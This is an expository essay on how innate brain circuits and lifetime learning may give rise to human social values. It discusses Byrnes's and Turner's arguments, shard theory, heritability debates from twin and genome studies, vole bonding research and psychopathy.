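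Byrnes describes the difficulty in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (first published in 2024). To an innate circuit, a world-model is an enormous set of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". Some combination of these entries means that Jun has just told you Xiu finds you attractive, and your heart races. Another combination means that Jun has told you the same about Fang, and you don't care. Innate circuits somehow react to the first and not the second, although both are made of the same kinds of data. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols get connected to what they stand for.

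### What a genome can reach

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner used this difficulty in an argument about where human values can come from. He starts with an AI whose builders want it to value trees. They expect it to form a concept of a tree much like ours, so they might try to write a reward function that inspects the trained network and counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. But they have to write the function before training, when nobody knows which weights will hold the concept or in what form. Evolution has the same problem with the brain, where even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.

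In Turner's account, the genome can reach any signal whose place in the brain is fixed before learning. For example, it could attach a crude detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the retina and have it trigger reward. It could not build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about death, because the place of that concept in the brain depends on learning. For the same reason, he rules out innate circuits that detect thoughts about gaining power, cheating on a partner, being swindled, or meeting someone of higher status. He had previously assumed that evolution simply rewarded people for thinking about helping their friends.

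Turner uses "specify" narrowly. Nearly everyone's visual cortex develops edge detectors, but he would not say the genome specifies them, because they come from learning in a world full of edges. His argument also doesn't strictly require learning from scratch, because a cortex with some useful starting weights could still represent "death" in an unpredictable location.

One objection is that concepts might always form in the same relative positions in the cortex, with shapes next to edges and people further along, so the genome could specify "person" by its position. Turner replies that the cortex develops a very different layout in people born blind. A circuit wired to the usual position of "person" would miss the concept in them, and they would grow up not caring about others, which is plainly false. He thinks this reply is decisive, but Laurence and Margolis weaken it with evidence that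 some areas, including one for faces, handle the same subject in blind people as in sighted people. Still, having a cortical area for faces is much less than having the concept of a person, let alone of a particular friend.

Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. The genome found a way to locate learned concepts, and the builders of an AI could do the same.
2. It found a way that they cannot copy.
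3. It does not locate most of these concepts at all, and human values grow out of much simpler innate machinery.

Turner believes the third. He at first put the chance that evolution had built a circuit that detects thoughts about other people at less than 4%. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 8%, and in August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of an argument from the 1950s. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate, and Daniel Lehrman pointed to research tracing it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Lehrman complained that when people call a behaviour "innate", they stop asking how it develops. His advice is good but has little bearing on whether a genome can reach a learned concept. Turner's percentages express how convinced he was and don't come from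 a calculation.

### Imprinting

A newly hatched chick follows the first suitable moving thing it sees, nearly always its mother, and soon follows only her. Its genome doesn't specify what that particular hen looks like, so the chick has come to want something it had to learn to recognize.

Jacob Cannell, who argued that most human values come from empowerment, replied to Turner that evolution has repeatedly solved this problem with a method he calls proxy matching. An innate detector responds to something simple, such as a large moving object that stays close by. While the detector is active, the learning part of the brain forms its own detailed picture of the object, and this picture gradually takes over from the detector. The detector can be very crude because it only has to distinguish a chick's mother from the few other things the chick meets in its first days. It fails when something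 else fits the description, as when birds have imprinted on people and gliders.

Experiments support the division into two systems. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn and Mark Johnson found that chicks with damage to a small area of the forebrain no longer learned to prefer an object they had been shown, but still tended to approach a stuffed hen. The innate preference was for something like a head and neck, and those of other species attracted the chicks about as well.

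Cannell thinks sexual attraction works similarly. Innate circuits respond to the general human form and to signs such as symmetry, and another circuit turns off attraction to the people who were most familiar in childhood. People make the mistakes we would expect from such circuits. Pictures arouse them, and relatives who grew up apart are sometimes attracted to each other. In his explanation of jealousy, attraction first fixes attention on one person, and innate circuits then respond to signs of that person's interest in somebody else, such as gaze, smiles, laughter and touch.

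Turner accepts that imprinting happens but doesn't think it answers his argument, because the senses can detect a large moving object directly, so the genome can specify it. He asks what the proxy would be for "someone is cheating me", and every candidate he can think of seems implausible to him. Another reader suggested that the genome could pick out family by storing the face a child sees most often in its early years. Turner agreed that it could, but did not think this would locate the concept of family in the child's world-model.

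This disagreement is partly about words, but it is also about how the innate circuits relate to the learned concept of the mother. The circuits might end up with a lasting connection to that concept. Or the detector might only trigger rewards, while the learner forms a concept of its mother because the concept helps it get them. The chick follows her in both cases, but in the second, which is closer to Turner's view, the genome has no link to the concept.

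### Finding a concept by its examples

Another reply to Turner is that the genome doesn't need to encode where a concept is in the brain if the concept can be identified by what activates it. As an unrealistic example, suppose the genome contained a few pictures of trees. Once the brain had matured, some mechanism could present the pictures and connect reward to whichever neuron responded most.

A neuron for trees might respond to pictures of an oak, a pine and a palm at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, a total of 2.6. A neuron for green things might respond at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, a total of 2.5, so the search barely distinguishes the two. If the genome adds a picture of a bare tree in winter, to which the tree neuron responds at 0.8 and the green neuron at 0.1, the totals become 3.4 and 2.6. A few well-chosen examples can therefore be enough to attach the drive to the right concept, but badly chosen ones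 will attach it to a similar one.

The reader who proposed this didn't expect the examples to be literal pictures. For death, they might be relations to other experiences. Death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves those who die unable to do anything. These examples would not sharply define death, which might be why cultures differ over ghosts and the afterlife but agree that a dead lion can't bite.

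Turner answers that helplessness and dreamless sleep are also learned concepts, so the genome would first need a way to find them. A defender of his view added that adults often have to explain to children that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, which would be odd if an innate fear attached to the concept of death once a child learned it. People may fear death simply because it would end everything else they want. The proposer conceded that this was possible. Turner grants that some genome could in principle do such a search, but he compares the idea to the many schemes for controlling AI that sound plausible but fail when someone tries them.

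Neither side says much about what would do the searching. An ordinary learning rule could do it by strengthening connections from whatever neurons are active when an innate signal fires. After enough occasions, this will find the neurons that best predict the signal, without any stored pictures.

### Signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner's argument starts too late in evolution. Long before the cortex evolved, organisms without neurons sought food, avoided danger and grew into complicated shapes. Their genomes already encoded control systems with something like goals. When larger brains evolved, the genome could connect the new tissue to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's own state, rather than having to connect reward to raw sights and sounds.

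In Kulveit's account, an old circuit registers hunger or fear, and the cortex learns to predict the resulting signal by learning what leads to it. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a knife therefore triggers the chemistry of fear, and the person plans to avoid him. Kulveit concludes that concepts important to survival are tied to the old circuits from the moment the concepts form. He uses the framework of active inference, in which an inborn expectation of not being hungry functions as a drive.

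*Neural Circuits of Interoception* (Berntson and Khalsa, 2021) describes the anatomy he needs, with signals travelling in both directions and cortical areas helping to recognise and regulate the state of the body. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits. But he asked whether anyone knows that these circuits give the genome access to abstract concepts, and he couldn't see how bodily signals would make it any easier to produce love for one's family.

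That second objection seems right. A bodily signal has a fixed meaning for the cortex, which explains how the thought of a knife can frighten us once we have learned that knives are dangerous. But it doesn't explain what first triggers the signal for love, loyalty or shame. For those, something must recognise a social situation before the cortex understands it.

### From a spider to the word "spider"

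Byrnes agrees with Turner that the genome can't directly specify a learned concept, and with Kulveit that old circuits anchor innate drives. His solution depends on the Thought Assessors, learned circuits that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

He uses a spider as an example. A detector in the brainstem responds to a certain kind of blob moving in a certain way by triggering a jolt of alarm, and a Thought Assessor learns to predict that jolt. Later, when somebody says that there is a spider behind you, the word and the mental image activate enough of the same neurons for the Thought Assessor to predict alarm, and this prediction sets off the reaction even though no spider is in sight. The detector itself remains crude, so it will react to a centipede and may miss a venomous spider that sits still.

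If you were daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, the alarm could easily attach to the daydream instead of the spider. Byrnes suggests that the reflex that turns your eyes to the spider also pushes the daydream out of the cortex, and that the Thought Assessor learns only while you are attending to what you see.

A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* doubted that this learning is selective enough. The reader argued that if a spider jumps onto an old exercise bike in a dark basement, you are looking at the bike too, yet nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first said attention would settle on the spider, then admitted that the reader had a point. He now thinks you learn a very slight fear of the bike, the basement and the lighting, and that you would notice your fear of the bikes if spiders jumped out of five of them in five different places.

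In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains why the prediction has to feed into the reward itself. If only the sight of a spider were punished, you could close your eyes and feel better. You might avoid hidden spiders for a while because they resemble visible ones, but experience would soon teach you that a hidden spider isn't punished, and the avoidance would fade. If the thought of a hidden spider sets off a real punishment, the avoidance lasts. In this way, an innate drive can come to concern something that no innate detector could detect.

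The method works only for concepts that regularly occur with some innate signal. Byrnes accepts this limit and says the method could not make people want to maximise the number of copies of their genes. People generally don't want this, which is some evidence for his view. Natural selection favours gene copies above everything else, so if the genome could attach reward to any concept, we might expect this one to be among the first. The evidence isn't very strong, though, because nobody had the concept for nearly all of human history.

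### From tickling to a joke

Laughter shows how far one innate reaction might travel. In 2023 Byrnes proposed a rule for it, which runs roughly as follows:

laugh if there is some evidence of danger, and stronger evidence of safety, and company

When a parent tickles a baby, the quick touches on the belly and ribs are some evidence of an attack, but the parent's voice and smell are stronger evidence of safety. The baby laughs without having learned anything about tickling. Rats seem to react similarly. When a researcher tickles young rats, they give high-pitched chirps and come back for more. Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht reported in 2016 that rats chirped much less when tickled on a high platform under bright light, which frightens them. That fits the rule, since the evidence of safety no longer outweighed the evidence of danger. In 2023 Brecht's laboratory found neurons that responded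 to tickling and play in the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that also controls escape, and rats that have lost their cortex still play-fight.

After a few rounds, the baby starts to laugh when the parent's fingers wriggle in the air, because a Thought Assessor has learned that the sight comes before the touch.

A joke depends on much more learned knowledge than tickling does. Suppose a colleague says gravely, "The boss has read that email you sent to everyone," pauses, and adds, "She says your lasagne needs more salt." The first sentence is frightening only to someone who knows about bosses, email and being fired. Over years of experience, that person's Thought Assessors have learned to predict alarm from such thoughts, and they do so now. The second sentence removes the threat, and the colleague is grinning. The midbrain circuit receives the same combination as in tickling, a small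 alarm and a larger reassurance in company, and needs no information about the joke's content.

The rat experiments support the beginning of this path, but the rest is conjecture. Puns are an awkward case because it's hard to say what the danger is. People also laugh alone at books, although much less often than they laugh in company, and Byrnes would say that imagining the author or the characters counts as company.

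### Sympathy

Innate drives that concern other people's feelings are harder to explain than those that concern spiders, because no sense organ detects what other people feel. Byrnes's explanation has several steps, and he is less sure of the later ones.

Steven Byrnes's account begins with innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, footsteps and touch. Byrnes thinks they all switch on a single signal in the steering subsystem, which in effect indicates that one is thinking of another person. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this signal, so the signal can come on even when the other person is absent.

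Suppose you see your friend Zoe smile. You have learned from your own life that smiling goes with pleasure, so her smile weakly activates your concept of pleasure. That concept normally follows your own bodily state. Byrnes proposes that the person signal briefly turns your attention away from your own body, perhaps for a fraction of a second, so the concept can follow Zoe's state instead. A Thought Assessor that has learned from your own pleasures then sends the steering subsystem a message that means "pleasure". Because the person signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the pleasure as hers.

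Learning has to stop during that moment. Otherwise, if you often saw Zoe smile while feeling nothing in particular yourself, you would learn to be indifferent to her. At a learning rate of 0.1, each smile would remove a tenth of the remaining link between the concept of pleasure and the signal for it, leaving about 12% (0.9²⁰) after 20 smiles. Byrnes therefore supposes that this Thought Assessor learns only while you are paying attention to your own body.

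One reader objected that being happy feels quite different from thinking that someone else is happy. Byrnes replied that the two only have to overlap, just as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" both involve the concept of juggling. The reader suggested instead that people have innate detectors for facial expressions. Byrnes doubts this because people blind from birth seem to have normal social intuitions.

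The last step turns Zoe's pleasure into a reward for you. In simplified form:

reward = importance of the person × friend or enemy × the person's apparent pleasure

The importance comes from how strongly the encounter rouses you, and the middle term is positive for friends and negative for enemies. If Zoe's importance is 0.8, her pleasure is 0.5 and she counts as a friend (+1), your reward is 0.4. If she counts as an enemy (−1), the same pleasure gives you a reward of −0.4, so one circuit would produce both compassion and spite.

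Some evidence comes from rats. In 2015, Cristina Márquez and colleagues found that rats tended to choose the arm of a maze that fed a partner as well as themselves, as long as the partner visibly tried to reach the food. In 2014, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats would free a trapped stranger of their own strain but not one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed members of that strain but not their own, so upbringing determines whom rats help. But Byrnes points out that rats don't need to imagine each other's feelings to do this, because they might simply find a happy squeak rewarding to hear. He also knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite an enemy.

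Nobody has found the friend-or-enemy neurons either. Byrnes expects two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness. *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies suggesting that hypothalamic activity can settle at any of a range of levels, and so encode the intensity and duration of a state such as aggression. That makes a graded signal for friend and enemy plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

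Sympathy of this kind also gives people a reason to ignore suffering. If a friend's misery hurts you, you can help the friend, think about something else, or come to see the friend as an enemy, as unimportant, or as hardly a person. You can't simply decide to believe that the friend is fine, because the world-model learns from prediction and not from what would be pleasant to believe, though wishful thinking can still affect beliefs indirectly. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people so often don't ignore suffering. Part of his explanation is that they want others to think well of them.

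### The wish for approval

That wish seems to require the steering subsystem to also register that Zoe is pleased with *you*, not just that she is pleased. Byrnes argues that the same circuit already provides this information. It responds most strongly when someone catches your eye, turns to face you or calls out to you, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. Over many encounters, the rewards therefore go mostly to thoughts of other people liking you.

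| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | You want them to be happy (sympathy) | You want them to think well of you (approval) |
| Enemy | You enjoy their suffering (schadenfreude) | You want to provoke them |

A reader asked how a circuit that can't interpret words could detect that Zoe is speaking to you and not to somebody else. A voice that breaks a silence might be enough in some cases, but not at a party. Byrnes also cites people born blind as evidence against innate detectors for expressions, but his own best example of a trigger is eye contact, which they never experience. He would have to say that voices and touch can be triggers without it. A fair test would be whether people born blind care about approval as much as others do, and in the same way.

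In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces much of human behaviour to this one wish, including taking credit, avoiding blame and following norms. Since a thought can trigger the reward, imagining an admirer is also rewarding, though less so than meeting one. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and that it feels like pride. This would explain why people often follow a norm even when nobody can find out. Knowing that nobody is watching doesn't immediately cancel the feeling, just as sitting on a box with a large spider inside is unpleasant even if you know the box is sealed.

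It also suggests how people could seek status without an innate concept of it. Someone who longs to be a film star may never think about status. People also compete for prestige on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, which Byrnes explains as a generalisation from approval they first received in person.

A wish for approval does not as easily explain why people punish others. A reader pointed out that scolding someone for bad clothes wins approval only where people already take scolding as a sign of good taste, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes accepted this and proposed two stages. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth argues for sushi, and Beth starts to feel slightly like an enemy, so Alice gets angry. Everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they dislike. In the second, Carol can therefore show Doris that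 she shares her taste by getting angry at somebody who doesn't. Byrnes has not yet worked out how the first stage shifts the friend-or-enemy signal.

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and the learned predictions "rock-solid in my mind", feels fairly good about the role of attention, and describes the particular social drives as speculative and oversimplified at best. The experimental evidence weakens in roughly the same order.

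| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Innate detectors respond to others of one's species | Chicks, newborn babies, many animals' social behaviour | Well supported, though the location in humans is uncertain |
| Learned predictions extend innate reactions to new cues | Ordinary conditioning, the salt lever | Well supported in general, untested for the person signal |
| One signal means "I am thinking of another person" | None directly; Byrnes guesses at the preoptic area | Conjecture |
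| The signal turns attention from one's own body and stops learning | None directly | Conjecture |
| A friend-or-enemy signal reverses the reward | Rats help selectively; no such neurons found | The behaviour fits, the circuit is conjecture |
| The same circuit produces the wish for approval | Everyday observation | Conjecture |

In the abstract of the May 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes still only sketches an answer. To test it, he suggests that researchers find an innate face detector, trace where it sends its signals, and check whether each target also responds to voices and touch.

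### Values, or the conditions for values

Turner and his critics agree on more than their argument suggests. They all think that innate circuits use rough signs available to the senses or the body, and that learning builds on these signs with fairly reliable results. One reader complained that others might use "direct specification" for what Turner calls a roundabout method. Another proposed dropping the word "direct" and asking how much a given value changes when only the genes change, and how much when only the surroundings change.

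The two descriptions predict different effects of an unusual upbringing. If the genome specified a value such as loyalty to one's own kind, an unusual childhood might weaken the value but should not redirect it. If the genome supplies only a detector, a learning rule and a reward, the value will attach to whatever triggers the detector. The chick that follows a glider and the rat that rescues members of its foster strain both fit the second description. The evidence from people is less clear because nobody deliberately raises children in such conditions.

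Researchers also dispute how much genes contribute even to the motive for following norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes criticises the dominant theory that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this starts the process by which norms spread. That argument is compatible with Byrnes's theory, in which people inherit a desire for approval and the people around them decide what earns it. A boy who wears baggy jeans to impress his friends and a monk who fasts to be worthy of his order could be acting on the same innate drive.

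This also explains how values can be nearly universal without being written in the genome. Almost every child grows up among people who have faces, speak, feed them and show when they are pleased, and so gets the experience that the innate circuits rely on. Turner and Pope later built on this idea in shard theory, which treats values as the product of many separate histories of reward. If they and Byrnes are right, human values depend on both the genome and ordinary childhood experience.

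## What twins, species and individual differences show about the sources of values

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, published shard theory in September 2022. In their view, people have many separate habits of choice, which they call shards, rather than a long list of inherited values or one overall goal. Past rewards built each shard, and it becomes active in situations like those in which it formed.

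CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner was working, gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers an innate reward. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which influences their choices when friends are around but matters little when they are filling in a tax form. If several shards are active at once, each in effect bids for the plans that used to satisfy it. One reader noticed that lampreys seem to choose actions similarly. Regions of the lamprey's pallium, the forerunner of the cortex, each promote one action, such as fleeing or mating, and the striatum lets the strongest bid through.

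Supporters think shard theory explains why hardly anyone wants an electrode that would stimulate the brain's reward circuits directly. In their view, people already have shards for friends, food and work, and the electrode would satisfy none of them. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that billions of people already chase artificial rewards, and that the theory would have to explain why some become addicted to fentanyl and others don't.

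### Miller's figures

Miller's main criticism, in October 2022, was that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory. He argued that Pope and Turner's acceptance of some innate rewards does not distinguish them from even the most radical behaviourists, who also accepted a few. He objected especially to their assumption that most of the brain's circuits learn from scratch, and he cited evidence that genes influence almost every trait on which people differ.

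| What researchers measured | Heritability |
|---|---|
| 17,804 human traits, in over 14 million pairs of twins | 0.49 on average |
| The five main personality traits, in 134 studies | About 0.40 |
| General intelligence in infancy | About 0.20 |
| General intelligence in adulthood | About 0.80 |
| Animal behaviour, from 476 estimates in many species | 0.24 on average |

The rise in the figures for intelligence supports his argument, because he would expect the influence of genes to fade with age if they only set up a few simple rewards before birth and experience did the rest. He also cited brain scans showing that genes affect the wiring of the whole cortex, not only the regions beneath it.

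Miller went too far in saying that the family environment twins share typically had a negligible effect in the largest of these analyses. *Missing compared to what?* gives that analysis's average for the shared environment as 0.17, about a third of its figure for genes.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is a fraction:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Variance measures how widely people differ. Suppose people's scores on a patriotism survey have a variance of 4. If the variance would be only 2 were everyone's DNA the same, the heritability is (4 − 2) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

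Researchers usually estimate this from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins' scores correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, the simplest calculation is:

- heritability = 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4
- shared environment = (2 × 0.4) − 0.6 = 0.2
- everything else, including errors in the survey = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

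The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins', except where the twins' own behavior makes them so. It also assumes that the effects of different genes simply add together.

Heritability measures differences between people, so it can't show whether a value that everybody holds is innate. If all people disliked pain equally, the genetic and total variances would both be zero, and heritability would be undefined. If a few people disliked it less because of injuries, heritability would be close to zero, even though the dislike is innate. In *Heritability*, Byrnes makes the same point about arms. Genes build them, but differences in how many arms people have come mostly from accidents. Conversely, divorce is heritable, presumably because personality is, even though the genome doesn't contain the concept of marriage.

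Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, defends heritability against the psychologist Eric Turkheimer, who denies that it measures how genetic a trait is. Morris argues that people who ask how genetic something is are always asking about differences within some population. That's a fair answer if we want to know why one voter is more patriotic than another, but it doesn't help us work out what the cortex contains before it learns. Miller's figures show that genes influence what people want, which neither Pope nor Byrnes denies.

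### Different drives, different lives

Pope was surprised that Miller read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. His rough prior was that genes explain about half the variance in a trait, including values. He described shard theory as an account of *how* genes can influence values, given Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts. He said it rules out only extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason to expect everyone to have the same innate rewards. Breeders have produced tame foxes by selecting the friendliest in each generation, which suggested to him that the foxes' reward circuits varied from the start.

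Genes can also act through the architecture. Turner pointed out that mathematical skill is heritable, although evolution is very unlikely to have built algebra into the brain. Some people may have better hyperparameters in the regions that come to handle mathematics. Byrnes gave a similar answer about the brain scans. He already believes that the cortex's large-scale wiring is innate, so he expects it to be heritable. One of his readers suggested that genes can also act through the body. A child whose genes make them small and weak has more to fear from rough games and may learn to be anxious.

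Byrnes thinks learning from innate rewards actually predicts that heritability will rise with age. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that people gradually settle into whatever ways of living their own reward functions favour. The learning rule from the tone and juice example shows how this could work. Suppose each child starts with an opinion of parties that comes from upbringing and has nothing to do with genes. Each party then moves the opinion a tenth of the way towards how much that child innately enjoys them:

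opinion after n parties = (0.9ⁿ × starting opinion) + ((1 − 0.9ⁿ) × innate enjoyment)

If starting opinions and innate enjoyment vary equally and independently, and innate enjoyment differs only because of genes, the heritability of the opinion starts at 0 and rises to about 0.32 after 5 parties, 0.78 after 10 and 0.98 after 20. Real lives are much more complicated, but this rise is the trend Miller thought the theory could not explain.

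Parents have less control over this process than people might expect. They can praise a child a few times a day, and the child may not care. By Byrnes's rough figure, a child who enjoys defiant thoughts might be rewarded for them 3,000 times a day, always at exactly the right moment. He admits that nobody knows what innate reward makes defiance enjoyable. Some early learning lasts, such as a regional accent or certain phobias, but he thinks that moving house, changing jobs and falling in love usually change adults' lives enough for them to discover what suits them.

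Part of the disagreement is over the word "values", which Byrnes complains that Pope and Turner use for what he would call desires. He likes a particular brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and could list 5,000 more such things, but he obviously does not have a gene for each. Genes for taste help explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss beside the river would have made him like the river a bit more. He guesses that the innate reward circuits could be described in thousands of lines of code, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Pope and Turner call the circuits "crude", but he would not. A program thousands of lines long has room for many of the specialised motives that Miller believes in.

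Miller also worried that calling a value "learned" stops people from asking what it evolved to do. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long argued that a genome can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Miller said that lungs need air to grow properly, but nobody says they learn their structure from the atmosphere. Byrnes can accept most of this, because the innate drives in his account have evolutionary purposes too. But a person raised elsewhere might have loved a different river, whereas air does not determine which of many possible organs a lung becomes.

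### Do politics become more heritable?

To illustrate rising heritability, Byrnes imagines a girl, Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She never hears such ideas during her sheltered childhood, so she becomes authoritarian only when she encounters them as an adult. A 2009 study by Peter Hatemi and colleagues fits this story. Among American twins, genes had no detectable effect on political attitudes in childhood and adolescence, but they had a substantial effect from about age 20, when many of the twins had left home.

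More recently, Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, tested almost exactly Alice's case in 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. The researchers expected genes to matter more in the older groups, but according to Petrova (2026), in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, the genetic influence stayed about the same. The influence of surroundings that only the twins shared was almost nil at 15 but considerable at 21 and 27, perhaps because twins who are old enough to vote discuss politics with each other.

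This is only modest evidence against Byrnes's prediction, because the study compared different people at each age instead of following the same ones, and many of the differences between age groups were not statistically significant. The study also found that upbringing matters for some values more than others. Authoritarian people tend to marry each other and give their children both their genes and a strict upbringing. The home had little effect on whether children wanted their own group to dominate others. That desire depended more on each person's separate experiences.

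Upbringing most clearly affects which groups people join. Byrnes cites twin research in which a shared childhood strongly affected which party Americans supported and which religion people belonged to, but not how liberal or conservative they were. He suggests that people take on the party or religion of those around them and then find a place within it that suits their temperament, so a devout person might become a monk in one country and an imam in another.

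Researchers have paid less attention to other values. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, noted how little research there was on the origins of values, especially on genetic influences. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, put the heritability of concern for the environment at 0.53, above the average of 0.34 for the traits it measured. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, describes research by Timothy Bates suggesting that genes also influence whether people lean towards utilitarian or Kantian ethics.

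### Twins against DNA

All these figures come from comparing relatives, and geneticists now disagree about whether to trust such comparisons. The alternative is to compare pairs of strangers, who by chance share slightly more or less DNA than average. If pairs who share more are also more alike in a trait, genes probably affect it. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, did this with the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, and made a separate estimate from relatives in the same database.

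| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from strangers' genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| White blood cell count | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Number of children | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Across 34 traits, genome data accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, but the average heritability estimated from the genomes was only 0.28. Those who favour high estimates took the 88% as support for their view, because earlier DNA studies had left much of the expected genetic influence unexplained. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev notes that two other DNA-based methods also average about 0.30, while twin studies of similar traits give 0.50 to 0.60. He concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold because they underestimate the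 effects of environment.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks neither side has won. He observes in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* that the new figures are also low for traits like white blood cell count. One common explanation for inflated twin estimates is that people marry those who resemble them, but this doesn't fit white blood cell count because people don't choose spouses by it.

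For personality and mental health, Byrnes prefers another explanation, that genes act in combination. Identical twins share every combination of genes, whereas fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the combinations of two genes. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.2, the simple calculation gives a heritability of 0.6 and an impossible −0.1 for the shared environment. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* suggests that combinations may explain why the heritability of body mass index is about 0.7 in twin studies but only 0.3 when estimated from genomes. Gusev accepts that combinations may matter for body mass, but not for most traits. One of the methods he relies on compares siblings and should detect some effects of combinations, yet its heritability estimates also average about 0.30.

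In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer rejects the search for a true heritability because he thinks no trait has one. This follows fairly directly from the definition, since making schools more equal would raise the heritability of education without changing anyone's genes.

None of the 34 traits was a moral or political value, so the dispute over values has to rely on evidence from similar traits. Personality is probably the closest. *Personality Genomics* estimates that common genetic variants explain 5% to 15% of its variation, far below the 40% from relatives that Miller cited. Wainschtein and colleagues' estimates for education and intelligence fell from 48–61% to 32–34% after they adjusted for ancestry and birthplace. Political opinions also vary from place to place, so without that adjustment, DNA studies would probably overestimate genetic influence on them too.

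Learning from scratch is compatible with any of these numbers. But Byrnes also claims that inherited differences in reward functions are a major reason adults differ in personality. If the true figure is nearer 10% than 40%, those differences can explain much less.

### Two kinds of vole

Comparing similar species avoids one limit of heritability, because a trait shared by every member of a species can still differ between species. Prairie voles and montane voles are closely related North American rodents that look much alike. After mating, prairie voles usually form a lasting bond with their partner, and the father helps raise the young. Montane voles don't form such bonds.

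Researchers test whether a vole has bonded with its partner by tethering the partner at one end of a cage and a stranger at the other, then letting the vole wander for three hours. Prairie voles spend most of that time huddled with the partner, while montane voles tend to stay alone. Like a chick with its mother, the prairie vole has to learn which individual to prefer, but it seems to inherit a tendency to find that individual rewarding.

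In the 1990s, Thomas Insel and his colleagues found that prairie voles and montane voles have receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin in different parts of the brain. For example, prairie voles have many more oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens than montane voles do. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and their colleagues used a virus to add vasopressin receptors to the forebrains of male meadow voles, another species that does not normally bond. The males then preferred their partners. It looked as if adding a single kind of receptor could change what an animal cares about.

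The oxytocin half of that account now looks too simple. In 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and their colleagues bred prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. The voles still bonded with their mates, and the mothers still nursed their young. In 2025, Annaliese Beery's laboratory found that voles without the receptor had trouble with friendships, taking up to a week to prefer a familiar companion of their own sex, compared with about a day for ordinary prairie voles. Oxytocin seems to help voles bond faster and more selectively, but they can bond without it. Voles that never had the receptor may have developed other ways to bond, much as mice that lose their hunger neurons at birth still learn to eat.

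The comparison only approximately holds the learning system constant while changing an innate social drive. The nucleus accumbens belongs to what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem, so the number of receptors there may be a hyperparameter, and part of the difference may be in the architecture instead of the reward function. The two species also differ in many other genes and in their upbringing, since only young prairie voles usually grow up with an attentive father. Upbringing matters because meadow voles that Betty McGuire gave to prairie vole foster parents in the 1980s grew up to take better care of their own young.

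### People who care less

Psychopathy is a rough human counterpart. Psychopathic people show little guilt or concern for others and readily use them, but they score about average on intelligence tests. They can understand that someone is suffering without being much moved by it. We might expect this in a person with a normal capacity to build a world-model but weak innate social rewards.

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and their colleagues provided some support for this in 2013. They scanned criminal offenders with psychopathy while the men watched films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing away other hands. Brain regions that are active when people feel touch or pain themselves responded less in the offenders than in other men. When the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders apparently could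 share the feeling, but didn't do so spontaneously. In Byrnes's theory of sympathy, that might mean seeing another person doesn't draw their attention away from themselves.

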